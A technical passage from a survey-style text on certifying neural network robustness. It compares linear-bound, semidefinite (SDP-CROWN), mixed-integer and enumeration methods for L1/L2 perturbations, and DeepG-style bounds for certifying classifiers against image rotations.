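which is a plane above the product. Starting from (q₂ − q)(k − k₁) gives a second plane. CROWN-BaF always uses the first. If both values range from −1 to 1, the planes are q − k + 1 and k − q + 1, and each of them reaches 3. Their average is the constant 1, which is the true maximum of the product.

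Liu and colleagues therefore take a weighted average of the two planes and use gradient descent to find good weights, much as α-CROWN does for slopes. They tested single-word L1 changes on ten networks, with 140 problems for each. The search gave almost no improvement on a one-layer SST network, but on six-layer networks it certified radii up to 3.6 times the baseline's. It also raised the average time per problem on the six-layer SST network from 11 seconds to 974. A simpler version that picks one of the two planes by a fixed rule certified radii up to 1.8 times the baseline's in 13 seconds. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, by Huang, Wei and colleagues, also uses adjustable linear bounds for the products in attention layers.

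These improvements reduce functional loss and would help for any input shape. Both GaLileo and the method of Liu and colleagues build their bounds from a separate range for each value, so they still put a box around the hidden values.

An L1 radius in embedding space is also hard to interpret in practice. Liu and colleagues point out that the ball around one word's embedding may contain few real words. Certified radii shrink quickly when more words can change. For a three-layer SST network, GaLileo's average radius was 1.749 for one word but 0.186 when the five words with the smallest individual radii could change at once. Choosing the most fragile words accounts for part of that drop.

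Zhang and colleagues also certified small vision transformers for MNIST digits against L1 changes to the image. The average certified radius was 0.0096 with two layers, 0.00048 with three and 0.000088 with four. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 grey levels, one level is about 0.0039, so the two-layer radius allows a total change of two grey levels across the whole image. The three- and four-layer radii are smaller than one level, so they allow no change that an 8-bit image could store. Weng and colleagues certified an average radius of 5.10 for a small ReLU network on the same digits, so the transformers' radii are probably small mostly because attention layers are hard to bound.

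### A ball around the hidden neurons

To avoid the box around the hidden neurons, a verifier has to limit how they can vary together. Semidefinite programming does this by optimising over a matrix that represents the products of every pair of neurons. It gives tight bounds for L2 balls, but its running time grows with roughly the cube of the number of neurons, and it becomes impractical above about 10,000 neurons. Chiu and colleagues (2025) designed SDP-CROWN to get part of this precision with nearly as little computation as linear bound propagation.

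The sum of n ReLUs is the simplest example. A linear upper bound with slopes of ½ needs a constant at least as large as the maximum of Σ|xᵢ|/2, which is nρ/2 over a box of radius ρ but only √n·ρ/2 over an L2 ball of the same radius. With n = 784 and ρ = 1, the constant falls from 392 to 14. The linear term adds at most 14 over the ball, so the bound on the sum of ReLUs is 28, which is the true maximum.

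SDP-CROWN applies the same correction at every layer. It keeps α-CROWN's slopes but replaces the constant with a better one that only has to hold over a ball. A short formula gives this constant for any centre and needs one extra parameter per layer, whereas a full semidefinite method needs about n² parameters for a layer of n neurons. Chiu and colleagues proved that the constant is the best possible for a single layer of ReLUs when the ball is centred at zero. It can be looser for other centres.

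The method also needs a ball around the values in each later layer. A ReLU never increases the distance between two points, and a weight matrix increases it by at most the matrix's L2 Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the radius by these constants therefore gives a valid ball, but often one that is much too large. Take

z₁ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂,

with x in the unit disc. The reachable pairs of z₁ and z₂ form a thin ellipse along the diagonal, where z₁ and z₂ never differ by more than 0.2. The smallest circle around this ellipse has radius √2 and allows a difference of 2, ten times as much. SDP-CROWN can use an ellipse instead of a circle, but the ellipse's axes have to line up with z₁ and z₂, which does not help here.

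Chiu and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the thin ellipse itself, as the set of all Wx + b with x in the earlier ball, and named the method affine-image SDP-CROWN. To use this set, the verifier has to make sure that a large symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues, which would be slow to do exactly. They instead test whether each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This condition, called diagonal dominance, guarantees that no eigenvalue is negative. Some matrices without negative eigenvalues fail the test, so the shortcut is sound but can lose precision. Adjustable scaling factors recover some of the lost precision.

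The shortcut suits convolutional layers, where most entries of the matrix are zero. Two pixels interact only if they fall in the same window. With 4 × 4 windows, each pixel interacts with at most the 7 × 7 patch around it, and a graphics processor can compute just those entries. Affine-image SDP-CROWN also reduces functional loss by searching for its own slopes instead of taking them from α-CROWN.

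The table gives certified accuracy for L2 balls on 200 test images per network. The Lipschitz column uses the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. The attack column gives the share of images on which an attack failed, and no sound verifier can certify a larger share.

| Network and L2 radius | Lipschitz | Attack | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
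| MNIST MLP, 1.0 | 0.98 | 50.5% | 1.5% | 32.5% | 44% | 49.5% |
| MNIST ConvLarge, 0.3 | 1.21 | 84% | 0% | 79.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, 8/255 | 5.13 | 72.5% | 2.5% | 63.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| MNIST small, ordinary training, 0.15 | 1,132 | 98% | 3% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% |
| MNIST small, adversarial training, 0.25 | 514 | 98.5% | 0% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10 small, ordinary training, 8/255 | 325 | 75.5% | 5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% |
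| CIFAR-10 CNN-A, adversarial training, 32/255 | 632 | 63.5% | 0.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% |

Training kept the Lipschitz constants of the first three networks small, so a simple ball fits their hidden values well. SDP-CROWN comes within 9 points of the attack figure on the two convolutional networks. Both methods use the same ball on these networks, so the affine image does not contribute to the newer method's lead. The newer method gains the extra 3 points on each ConvLarge network by searching for better slopes.

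On the last four networks, the constants are in the hundreds or more, and the ball becomes far too large. The affine image helps here, even though Chiu and colleagues (2026) impose it only at the first layer. It raises certified accuracy on the adversarially trained MNIST network from 33% to 90.5%. On the two CIFAR-10 networks in this group, the best result is still at least 14 percentage points below the attack figure.

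The extra running time is modest. The affine-image method without splitting took 4 to 25 seconds per image on the networks with large constants, compared with 7 to 8 seconds for SDP-CROWN and about 2.5 for α-CROWN. Tightening the relaxation helped more than additional splitting did. β-CROWN, which adds branch-and-bound to α-CROWN, took more than 100 seconds per image and never proved more than 29.5% of the images on those networks.

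Chiu and colleagues (2025) also ran an older semidefinite verifier that keeps the full matrix, but they could only apply it to the smallest network, the MNIST MLP with 200 hidden neurons. It certified 53% of images at about 0.3 hours per image, while SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% at 2.5 seconds per image. The 53% is doubtful because in the 2026 paper, which reuses that network and radius, attacks failed on only 50.5% of the images. At least one of these figures appears to be wrong.

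### Does the affine-image method work for L1?

An appendix to the 2026 paper extends affine-image SDP-CROWN to every Lp ball with p from 1 to infinity, but the extension keeps less of the L1 ball's shape than its generality suggests.

The semidefinite method works with a matrix whose diagonal entries stand for the squares x₁², …, xₙ². An L2 ball limits the sum of these squares to at most ε². An L1 ball limits the sum of their square roots, which is not a convex constraint. Chiu and colleagues replace the set it defines with the smallest convex set that contains it, which is again the set where the squares add up to at most ε², so the semidefinite term is the same for L1 and L2. The result is still sound because every L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball of the same radius, but the L1 norm enters only through the dual norm rule.

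The sum of 784 ReLUs shows the effect. With slopes of ½ and ε = 1, the constant is 14, as for the L2 ball. The slopes add at most ½ over the L1 ball, because the largest coefficient is ½. The bound is therefore

(1 + √784)/2 = 14.5,

and no other slopes do better, since moving any of them away from ½ raises the constant by at least as much as it can save at the input. This is 27 times as tight as the 392.5 from CROWN and DeepT, but still 14.5 times the true maximum. The original SDP-CROWN constant combined with the dual norm rule gives the same 14.5, so the affine image adds nothing on this network.

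All the experiments in the 2026 paper use L2 balls, so they do not show how well the extension works on trained networks. The usual L1 radii are a reason for caution. Croce and Hein use an L1 radius of 12 for CIFAR-10. Since no colour value can change by more than 1, the square of each change is at most the size of the change, so a verifier could use an L2 ball of radius √12, or about 3.5, instead of 12. That is still about 28 times the largest L2 radius in the 2026 paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, 32/255.

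### Pairs, corners and exact search

Another way to keep the budget is to encode it as explicit constraints in the abstract domain. The octagon domain allows constraints of the form ±xᵢ ± xⱼ ≤ c on pairs of coordinates, which describe an L1 ball exactly in two dimensions. In higher dimensions, the tightest such constraints are |xᵢ| + |xⱼ| ≤ ε for every pair. The point (ε/2, ε/2, …, ε/2) satisfies all of them, yet its coordinates add up to nε/2. On the sum of 784 ReLUs, the best possible bound with octagon constraints is therefore 392, barely better than 392.5.

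Precision improves slowly as the groups get larger. If every group of k coordinates has its own budget constraint, the point with all n coordinates equal to ε/k is still allowed, so the sum can reach nε/k when the true limit is ε. Getting within a factor of 2 of that limit would take groups of 392 coordinates, and writing out the constraint for one such group takes 2³⁹² inequalities.

A linear program can describe the ball exactly without this explosion by using helper variables. One version writes the change in each pixel as δᵢ = pᵢ − mᵢ, where the increase pᵢ and the decrease mᵢ are both at least zero, and limits the sum of all 2n variables to ε. Limiting pᵢ to at most 1 − xᵢ and mᵢ to at most xᵢ also keeps each pixel between 0 and 1.

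A linear program with these variables and the usual triangle relaxations still gives 392.5 for the sum of ReLUs, because it doesn't include the constraint ReLU(δᵢ) ≤ pᵢ. Adding this inequality for each neuron limits the sum to p₁ + … + pₙ, which is at most ε, so the bound becomes exactly 1.

The same approach works for any first layer. Every point in an L1 ball is a weighted average of the ball's 2n corners. A ReLU is convex, so a neuron's output at that point is at most the same weighted average of its outputs at the corners. This gives a linear upper bound for each neuron, and the bounds preserve the L1 budget because all the neurons share the same averaging weights. The method needs 2n corner values per neuron, about twice as many numbers as the weight matrix. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, cite a 2021 verifier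 for L1 balls by Behl and colleagues, who used this approach with simplices. After the first layer, the reachable values no longer form an L1 ball or a simplex, so the verifier has to enclose them again and can lose precision.

Exact methods avoid all relaxation loss, but they have to search. Mixed-integer programming gives each undecided ReLU a variable d that is either 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, its output y satisfies

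y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d and y ≤ z − l(1 − d).

With d = 0 these constraints force y = 0, and with d = 1 they force y = z. The L1 ball adds 2n variables and one budget constraint, so it is almost as easy to encode as a box. Searching over the values of d takes most of the time. If d may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints reduce to the triangle, so the solver starts from the same bound of 392.5 on the sum of ReLUs.

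Results for L2 balls give some idea of how much such solvers help. Chiu and colleagues (2025) tested GCP-CROWN, which uses a mixed-integer solver to find extra inequalities for branch-and-bound, and gave the solver the exact L2 constraint. On the MNIST network with 200 hidden neurons, GCP-CROWN certified 41% of images, compared with 32.5% for SDP-CROWN, but it took 173 seconds per image instead of 2.5. On a convolutional network with about 4,800 neurons, it certified 19.5%, compared with 81.5% for SDP-CROWN. On MNIST ConvLarge, which has about 48,000 neurons, it certified none. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) extended mixed-integer programming to transformers by replacing softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise linear alternative, and tested it on a lane departure warning task. Liu and colleagues describe that approach as exact but less scalable than linear bounds.

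GeoCert, another exact method for ReLU networks, searches by distance instead. It starts in the linear piece that contains the image and moves outward through neighbouring pieces, nearest first, until it reaches a point where the answer changes. If it stops early, the distance covered is still a valid certificate. Its running time depends on how many pieces lie within the distance it covers. On the sum of 784 ReLUs, all 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces meet at the centre, so GeoCert would have to process every one before it could certify a radius above zero.

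A complete verifier can also split the set of allowed changes into parts and run linear bound propagation on each one. The input shape then affects how long the search takes. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen measured this effect for attacks that change at most t pixels by any amount. The smallest convex set containing all such images is the intersection of the pixel box and a stretched L1 ball, in which each pixel's change counts as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. For a uniformly mid-grey image, the stretched ball is an ordinary L1 ball.

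They worked out the exact range of a linear function over the intersection of the stretched ball and the pixel box. The function's largest possible increase there is the sum of the t largest increases that single pixels can cause. Over the stretched ball alone, it is t times the largest single-pixel increase. If t is 3 and the largest single-pixel increases are 5, 2 and 1, the function can increase by up to 8 over the intersection and up to 15 over the stretched ball. The two sets nevertheless have almost the same volume in high dimensions. Using the exact range made CoVerD, a complete verifier for few-pixel attacks, 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its most challenging benchmarks, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

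## Why do bounds on single pixels fail for rotated images?

Rotation has only one parameter, the angle, while an L1 perturbation of a handwritten digit can change 784 pixel values separately. Changing the angle moves every pixel at once, and a verifier that keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each pixel loses the connection between the pixels.

### How software rotates an image

To rotate an image, software usually takes each pixel of the new image, finds the point in the original that the rotation would carry there, and uses the brightness at that point. Moving each original pixel to its rotated position instead would leave gaps, because rotated pixels rarely land exactly on the grid.

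Let u and v be the horizontal and vertical distances from the centre of the image, in pixel widths. If the image turns anticlockwise by an angle θ, the new pixel at (u, v) comes from the point

u′ = u cos θ + v sin θ

v′ = v cos θ − u sin θ.

For a turn of 30°, the pixel at (5, 5) comes from the point (6.83, 1.83), which lies between four pixels of the original. Bilinear interpolation blends those four, giving more weight to the nearer ones. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, write the blended value as a sum over all pixels (m, n) of the original, where x(m, n) is a pixel's brightness:

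I(u′, v′) = Σ x(m, n) · max(0, 1 − |u′ − m|) · max(0, 1 − |v′ − n|).

Any pixel at least one unit away horizontally or vertically has a weight of zero, so at most four terms remain. In the example, the pixel at (7, 2) has a weight of 0.69, its neighbours at (6, 2) and (7, 1) have 0.14 each, and the one at (6, 1) has 0.03. The weights add up to 1 wherever all four pixels lie inside the image. Software commonly treats the area beyond the original image's border as black.

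### A curve inside a box

A 28 × 28 image is a point in a 784-dimensional space, with one dimension for each pixel. As the image rotates, this point moves along a curve. The curve bends because pixel values do not change at a steady rate. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, by Balunović, Baader and colleagues, gives an example in which one pixel of a digit falls only from 0.98 to 0.92 as the angle goes from about 6° to 23°, and then to 0.44 by 40°.

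The smallest box around the curve of rotated images gives each pixel its exact range, but it also contains every image that combines pixel values from different angles. Almost none of these images are rotations of the original. The curve fills none of the box's volume, while an L1 ball fills a small part of the box around it.

Two pixels are enough to show the loss. Suppose a white dot slides from one pixel to the next, so that their values are

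p₁ = t and p₂ = 1 − t, with t between 0 and 1.

As a dot moves between two pixels, their values p₁ and p₂ always sum to 1. Interval bounds only restrict each value to between 0 and 1, so they allow any sum from 0 to 2. A neuron that computes p₁ + p₂ − 0.5 is on for every position of the dot, but a verifier using intervals can't determine this. If the verifier instead keeps each pixel's value as a linear function of the dot's position t, the t terms cancel and the sum is exactly 1.

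The error grows with the number of pixels a dot can reach. A white dot near the edge of a digit image passes over about 20 pixels as the image rotates by 110°. The box around all these rotations contains both an entirely black image and one with an almost white arc along the dot's whole path. To prove robustness from this box, the verifier would have to show that the network gives the same answer for both.

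An L∞ ball is even less suitable, because it uses the same radius for every pixel. A point 10 pixels from the centre moves by about 0.17 pixels per degree, so a black pixel there, next to a white area, can become white after a rotation of less than 6°. At the side of a 224 × 224 image, about half a degree is enough. To include that change, the L∞ ball needs a radius of 1, the full range from black to white, and it then contains every possible image.

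For very small rotations, the L∞ radius is below 1 but still larger than most pixels need. Yang and colleagues calculated interval bounds for the pixels of digit images over angle ranges of 0.25°. The average interval was 0.010 wide, and the widest was 0.124. An L∞ ball large enough for the widest interval would allow every pixel about 12 times the average range. Doubling the angle range to 0.5° roughly doubled both widths, to 0.019 and 0.234.

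### How the error builds up

So far the range of each pixel has been exact. In practice a verifier has to calculate this range, and the simplest way is to replace every number in the rotation formulas with an interval and do the arithmetic one operation at a time.

As the angle θ varies from 0° to 30°, the pixel at (5, 5) has a horizontal source coordinate of 5 cos θ + 5 sin θ. The cosine lies between 0.866 and 1, so the first term lies between 4.33 and 5. The sine lies between 0 and 0.5, so the second term lies between 0 and 2.5. Adding these intervals gives a range of 4.33 to 7.5, but the true range is 5 to 6.83. The sum could reach 7.5 only if θ were 0° in the cosine and 30° in the sine.

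The interval for the vertical coordinate, 5 cos θ − 5 sin θ, is exact, however, because both terms fall as the angle grows and so reach their extremes together. It runs from 1.83 to 5.

The two intervals form a rectangle of possible source points, but the true points lie on a short arc inside it. Over the whole range of angles, points on the arc use 12 pixels of the original image, at most four at any one angle. Points in the rectangle use 25, so pixels that no rotation in the range would use can affect the result.

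Interpolation makes the error much larger. At any one angle the weights add up to 1, so a pixel can gain weight only if others lose it. Interval arithmetic gives each of the 25 weights its own range. The lower limits are all 0, and the upper limits add up to 17.4. If this part of the image is completely white, the rotated pixel has a value of exactly 1, but the intervals allow anything from 0 to 17.4. The verifier can cut this range back to between 0 and 1, but that includes every possible pixel value, so it gives no information about this pixel. Starting from the exact coordinate ranges would reduce the upper limit only to 11.8, so most of the error comes from treating the weights as independent.

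Smaller changes cause the same problem to a lesser degree. Yang and colleagues give the example of a 3 × 3 image that may grow or shrink by up to 2%, with the same interpolation. A corner pixel keeps a weight of 0.96 to 1 on its old value, while its two neighbours have weights of up to 0.02 each and the central pixel up to 0.0004. The upper limits add up to 1.04, so the corner's upper bound is 0.57, although none of the four averaged pixels is brighter than 0.55.

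These errors then enter the network as wider input ranges, where they leave more neurons undecided and enlarge their triangle relaxations.

### Checking every rotated image

The early tool VeriVis, from *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), does not use bounds. It rotates images without blending, by rounding each position to the nearest pixel. A slightly different angle therefore usually produces exactly the same image, so a range of angles produces only finitely many different images. VeriVis runs the network on all of them.

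To find them, VeriVis follows each pixel along its circular path around the centre. The pixel's rounded position changes only where the path crosses a line midway between two rows or columns of pixels. VeriVis calculates the angle of every such crossing for every pixel and sorts the angles. Between two neighbouring angles in the list, the rotated image stays the same.

For rotations of up to 2° either way, the list has at most 95,496 angles for a 224 × 224 image and 225,552 for a 299 × 299 image. The count grows roughly with the cube of the image's width, because a wider image has more pixels and the outer ones move farther. On a laptop with a graphics processor, VeriVis took an average of 714.5 seconds per image to check rotations for VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier far larger than the bound-based verifiers of the time could handle. VeriVis uses only the network's outputs, so the network's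 size affects only how long it takes to run. Over ten test images, VGG-19 gave the wrong top label for an average of about 25,300 rotated versions per image.

Enumeration is both sound and complete for this kind of rotation, but it cannot cover rotations that blend pixels, because pixel values then change continuously with the angle and there are infinitely many rotated images. Adding a second transformation also multiplies the number of cases, because VeriVis pairs every value of one parameter with every value of the other. A rotation of up to 2° and a change in size of up to 1% would give about 23 billion images at 224 × 224 pixels. At VGG-19's speed of 5.9 milliseconds per image, checking them all would take more than four years.

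### Dividing the angle range into boxes

Just over a year later, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) gave the first proof for rotations with blending in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. They applied interval arithmetic to the rotation procedure and passed the resulting box to their verifier, DeepPoly, which used linear bounds inside the network. Their interpolation weighted pixels by straight-line distance and rescaled the weights to add up to 1, so it differed slightly from the bilinear formula. They also corrected one of the errors described above by using the range of the averaged values to tighten each pixel's interval, since a weighted average cannot lie outside that range.

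The method was tested on one image of a handwritten 3 and a network with 610 hidden neurons. Each pixel could first change by up to 0.001, and the image could then be rotated by any angle from −45° to 65°. Checking every possible image individually is impossible, because the initial pixel changes alone create infinitely many starting images.

Singh and colleagues divided the angle range in two ways. They could pass several boxes to DeepPoly, each covering part of the range. They could also calculate each box from many smaller pieces, by applying interval arithmetic to every piece and taking the smallest box that contains all the results. The table shows their four attempts.

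| Boxes passed to DeepPoly | Pieces per box | Time for the rotation bounds | Time for the network | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 box of 110° | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | No |
| 1 box of 110° | 10,000 | 22.2 s | 1.8 s | No |
| 220 boxes of 0.5° | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | No |
| 220 boxes of 0.5° | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | Yes |

The two middle rows show the two sources of error separately. With a single box computed from 10,000 pieces, each piece covers about 0.01°, so interval arithmetic adds little error and the box is close to the smallest possible. The proof still fails because the box contains too many images that are not rotations. With 220 boxes of one piece each, every box covers a short stretch of the curve, but the proof fails because interval arithmetic makes some pixel ranges too wide. The proof succeeds only when each box covers a short stretch and has accurate pixel ranges.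 The successful proof uses 66,000 pieces and takes about eight minutes for a single image on a small network.

Balunović and colleagues later tested interval bounds on more images, again using DeepPoly to analyse the network. For rotations of digits by up to 30° either way, they could prove only 7.1% of the correctly classified images robust with intervals, although 100 random rotations of each image produced no misclassifications. For rotations of up to 2° on a CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 neurons, the figure was 1.3%. With a tighter enclosure of the rotations, the same verifier proved most of these images robust, so the networks were not the main obstacle.

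### Linear bounds on each operation

The verifier can improve on intervals by keeping the connection to the angle, as in the example of the sliding dot. It gives each intermediate value a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the angle. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, point out that intervals are the special case in which these functions have zero slope.

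This helps with the coordinate 5 cos θ + 5 sin θ. Between 0° and 30°, the sine and cosine curves each lie above the straight line joining their endpoints and below their tangent at 15°. Adding the lines for the two terms gives a range of 5 to 7.05. The lower limit is now exact, and the upper limit is much closer to the true maximum of 6.83 than the 7.5 from intervals.

Multiplication is harder to bound tightly. Interpolation multiplies a horizontal weight by a vertical weight, and both depend on the angle. Suppose that over some range of angles the weights are t and 1 − t, where t runs from 0 to 1. Their product never exceeds ¼. The two planes that transformer verifiers use to bound products give upper bounds of t and 1 − t here, and each reaches 1. The weighted average of the two with the lowest maximum is the constant ½, still twice the true maximum. The bounds are loose because the planes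 must hold for every pair of weights between 0 and 1, including (1, 1), which no angle produces. A bound designed for the whole expression t(1 − t) could be ¼.

The absolute values and maxima in the interpolation formula have sharp bends, so each needs its own straight-line bounds, much as a ReLU does. The bounds for each operation have to cover all the values that the previous bounds allow, including those that no angle produces, so the bounds get looser with each step. Cohen and colleagues also attribute the loose bounds in later tools to this approach of bounding one operation at a time.

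To measure how much linear bounds improve on intervals, Balunović and colleagues built DeepPoly-style rules for the additions and multiplications in geometric transformations. With intervals, they could not prove any images robust in any of three tests. With the new rules, they proved 14% robust for shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, 23% for size changes of up to 4% and 12% for shearing, a sideways slant, of up to 10%. When they bounded the whole transformation at once, they proved 90%, 75% and 38%, so the operation-by-operation rules missed most of the provably robust images. None of these tests involved rotation, which also requires bounds on the sine and cosine.

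## How can all rotations of an image be enclosed tightly?

At each angle, a rotated pixel has a single value that software can compute directly. Balunović and colleagues therefore bounded the pixel's final value as a function of the angle, rather than bounding each operation separately. Their tool, DeepG, encloses the curve of each pixel's values between two straight lines.

A verifier such as DeepPoly can use these lines directly. It treats the angle as the network's only input and the pixels as a first layer of neurons, each with a lower and an upper linear bound. The verifier substitutes back through the network to the pixels, then substitutes the pixels' bounds to get a linear function of the angle. This function's smallest value is at one end of the angle range.

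### DeepG's three steps

Let p(φ) be the value of a pixel when the image turns by an angle φ. For the lower line, DeepG looks for a slope w and a constant b such that

b + wφ ≤ p(φ) for every φ in the range,

with the average gap between the line and the curve as small as possible. The upper line works the same way with the signs reversed.

The first step is to rotate the image by N randomly chosen angles and fit a line to the resulting pixel values. The line must not rise above any of the N samples, and its average gap to them should be as small as possible. This is a linear program with two unknowns, the line's slope w and intercept b. A line's average height over the samples equals its height at the average sampled angle, so the program finds the line that is highest at that angle without rising above any sample. Cohen and colleagues proved that the best line always touches at least one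 sample. If it touched none, raising it by half the smallest gap would keep it below every sample and reduce the average gap.

This line may still rise above the curve between the samples. The second step is to find out by how much. Write b′ and w′ for the values from the first step and define the overshoot as

f(φ) = b′ + w′φ − p(φ),

which is positive wherever the line is too high. If L is a Lipschitz constant for f, then on an interval with centre c and width h, the overshoot is at most f(c) + Lh/2. DeepG calculates this limit, splits the interval that has the highest limit, and repeats. It stops when no limit exceeds the largest overshoot found so far by more than a tolerance ε. This is branch-and-bound applied to the angle instead of the network.

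To find L, DeepG applies interval arithmetic to the derivative of f. Earlier methods applied intervals to the pixels themselves, which gave very loose bounds. In DeepG, a loose interval makes L larger than necessary, so the search needs more splits and takes longer, but it still ends within ε of the true maximum. If the derivative has the same sign throughout an interval, the maximum is at one of the interval's ends, so DeepG doesn't need to split it further.

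The third step lowers the line by v + ε, where v is the largest overshoot found. The slope stays the same, and the new constant is b = b′ − v − ε.

The proof that the new line is sound is short. When the search stops, f(φ) ≤ v + ε for every φ in the range. Therefore

b + wφ = b′ + w′φ − (v + ε) ≤ b′ + w′φ − f(φ) = p(φ).

The line is sound after the shift even if the first step fitted it poorly, but a line fitted to too few samples may be looser.

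### One pixel worked through

Balunović and colleagues illustrate the method with the pixel at (5, 1) in an image of a digit, for angles from 0 to π/4 radians (45°). The table gives the pixel's value at five sampled angles and the height of the line at each, before and after the shift.

| Angle φ in radians | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
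| Fitted line, 1.07 − 0.90φ | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Sound line, 0.97 − 0.90φ | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

The linear program returns the line 1.07 − 0.90φ, which passes through the first and last samples. At φ = 0 the line is at 1.07, which is at least 0.07 too high because no pixel can be brighter than 1.

To see how the search works, suppose that f changes by at most 1 per radian. The range is about 0.8 wide and its centre is near 0.4, where the line is 0.21 below the curve. The overshoot is therefore at most −0.21 + 0.4 = 0.19 anywhere in the range. After one split, the centre of the left half is near 0.2, where the line is 0.08 below the curve, so the limit for that half is −0.08 + 0.2 = 0.12. More splits lower the limits further. With a tolerance of 0.02, DeepG finds a largest overshoot of 0.08, and the sound constant is

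1.07 − 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.97.

The shift raises the average gap at the five samples from 0.09 to 0.19. The original gap of 0.09 exists because the curve arches upwards, so a straight line that stays below both ends has to pass well below the middle.

### How good are the lines?

Balunović and colleagues proved that DeepG's lines are asymptotically optimal. For every δ > 0, given enough samples, the average gap of DeepG's lower line is with high probability within δ + ε of the smallest average gap that any sound lower line could have. The same holds for the upper line. Another method that uses one lower and one upper line per pixel can therefore improve very little on DeepG's average gap.

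The theorem compares lines only with other lines. If a pixel's curve bends, even the best line leaves a gap that more samples don't remove. The theorem also treats each pixel separately, so it does not imply that the enclosed set shrinks towards the exact set of rotated images. For a particular network, a line with a different slope might give a better bound on the margin than the line with the smallest average gap.

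The theorem doesn't give the number of samples needed, so Balunović and colleagues measured it for rotations of up to 2° combined with size changes of up to 5%.

| Samples | Tolerance ε | Average distance between the two lines | Images proved robust | Time for the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 54.8% | 1.1 s |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 96.5% | 1.2 s |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 97.8% | 4.9 s |
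| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 98.2% | 46.1 s |

The tolerance made the biggest difference. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 with the same 100 samples raised the share proved robust by more than 40 percentage points and took an extra tenth of a second. The last two rows together added only 1.7 points, while the running time increased nearly 40-fold. The distance between the lines levelled off at about 0.005, slightly more than one of the 256 grey levels. Most of that remaining distance probably comes from curvature.

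### What DeepG proved

The main experiments used 100 random test images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. The network for the two greyscale datasets had three layers and 9,618 neurons, and the one for CIFAR-10 had four layers and 45,216 neurons. Balunović and colleagues trained a separate network for each transformation, using randomly transformed images and adversarial noise. They then gave DeepPoly either DeepG's lines or interval bounds and compared the results. Both methods divided the parameter ranges in the same way, and the interval bounds were computed from enough small pieces that they took about as long as DeepG.

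The table shows the results of the tests that include rotation, as shares of the images that the network classified correctly. The attack column gives the share of these images for which at least one of 100 random transformations changed the network's answer.

| Dataset | Transformation, in either direction | Attack succeeded | Proved with intervals | Proved with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation 30° | 0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
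| MNIST | Rotation 5°, scaling 5%, contrast and brightness | 0% | 0% | 34.0% |
| MNIST | Rotation 2°, scaling 2%, shearing 2%, contrast and brightness | 0% | 1.0% | 72.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Rotation 10°, contrast and brightness | 3.6% | 0% | 71.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Rotation 3°, scaling 3%, shearing 2% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 5.6% | 0% | 54.2% |
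| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 1°, scaling 1%, contrast and brightness | 3.8% | 0% | 54.4% |

For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, DeepG proved 87.8% of the images robust and the attack broke 10.8%, leaving only 1.4% undecided. Combined transformations were harder to verify. On the second MNIST test, DeepG proved only 34% of the images robust, although the attack never succeeded. That test has four parameters, because contrast and brightness vary separately. Each bound is therefore a flat surface over a four-dimensional box instead of a line, and halving each range produces 16 smaller boxes. Even so, a summary review for the conference described the paper by Balunović and colleagues as apparently the first to verify non-trivial combinations of such transformations.

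DeepG also worked on much larger networks, though only for rotations of up to 2°. It proved 91.1% of the images robust on ResNet-Tiny, the 312,000-neuron network on which intervals had proved only 1.3%. On ResNet-18, which has 558,000 neurons, DeepG proved 82.2% and intervals 77.8%. ResNet-18 was trained with DiffAI, which trains a network on bounds like those a verifier computes. This made the network easier to verify, even with intervals, but ResNet-18 classified only 40.2% of images correctly, compared with 83.8% for ResNet-Tiny.

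Calculating the lines that bound the pixel values took an average of 25 seconds per image. DeepPoly then took 528 seconds per image on ResNet-Tiny and 1,652 seconds on ResNet-18, so calculating the lines took less than 5% of the total time.

On small networks, the pixel bounds can take up a larger share of the total running time. Each pixel of a digit needs a lower and an upper line, so every part of the angle range requires 1,568 linear programs and as many searches for the largest overshoot. A CIFAR-10 image needs 6,144 of each. A conference reviewer of the paper by Balunović and colleagues thought that this looked extremely demanding computationally. The reviewer suggested using a looser shift that takes less computation, and dividing the angle range further whenever the verifier failed. Balunović and colleagues defended the tight bounds by pointing to the difference in running time between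 the two stages. When the network analysis takes 20 times as long as the pixel bounds, as it did on ResNet-Tiny, it makes sense to spend time on bounds that avoid repeating the analysis.

### Several lines per pixel

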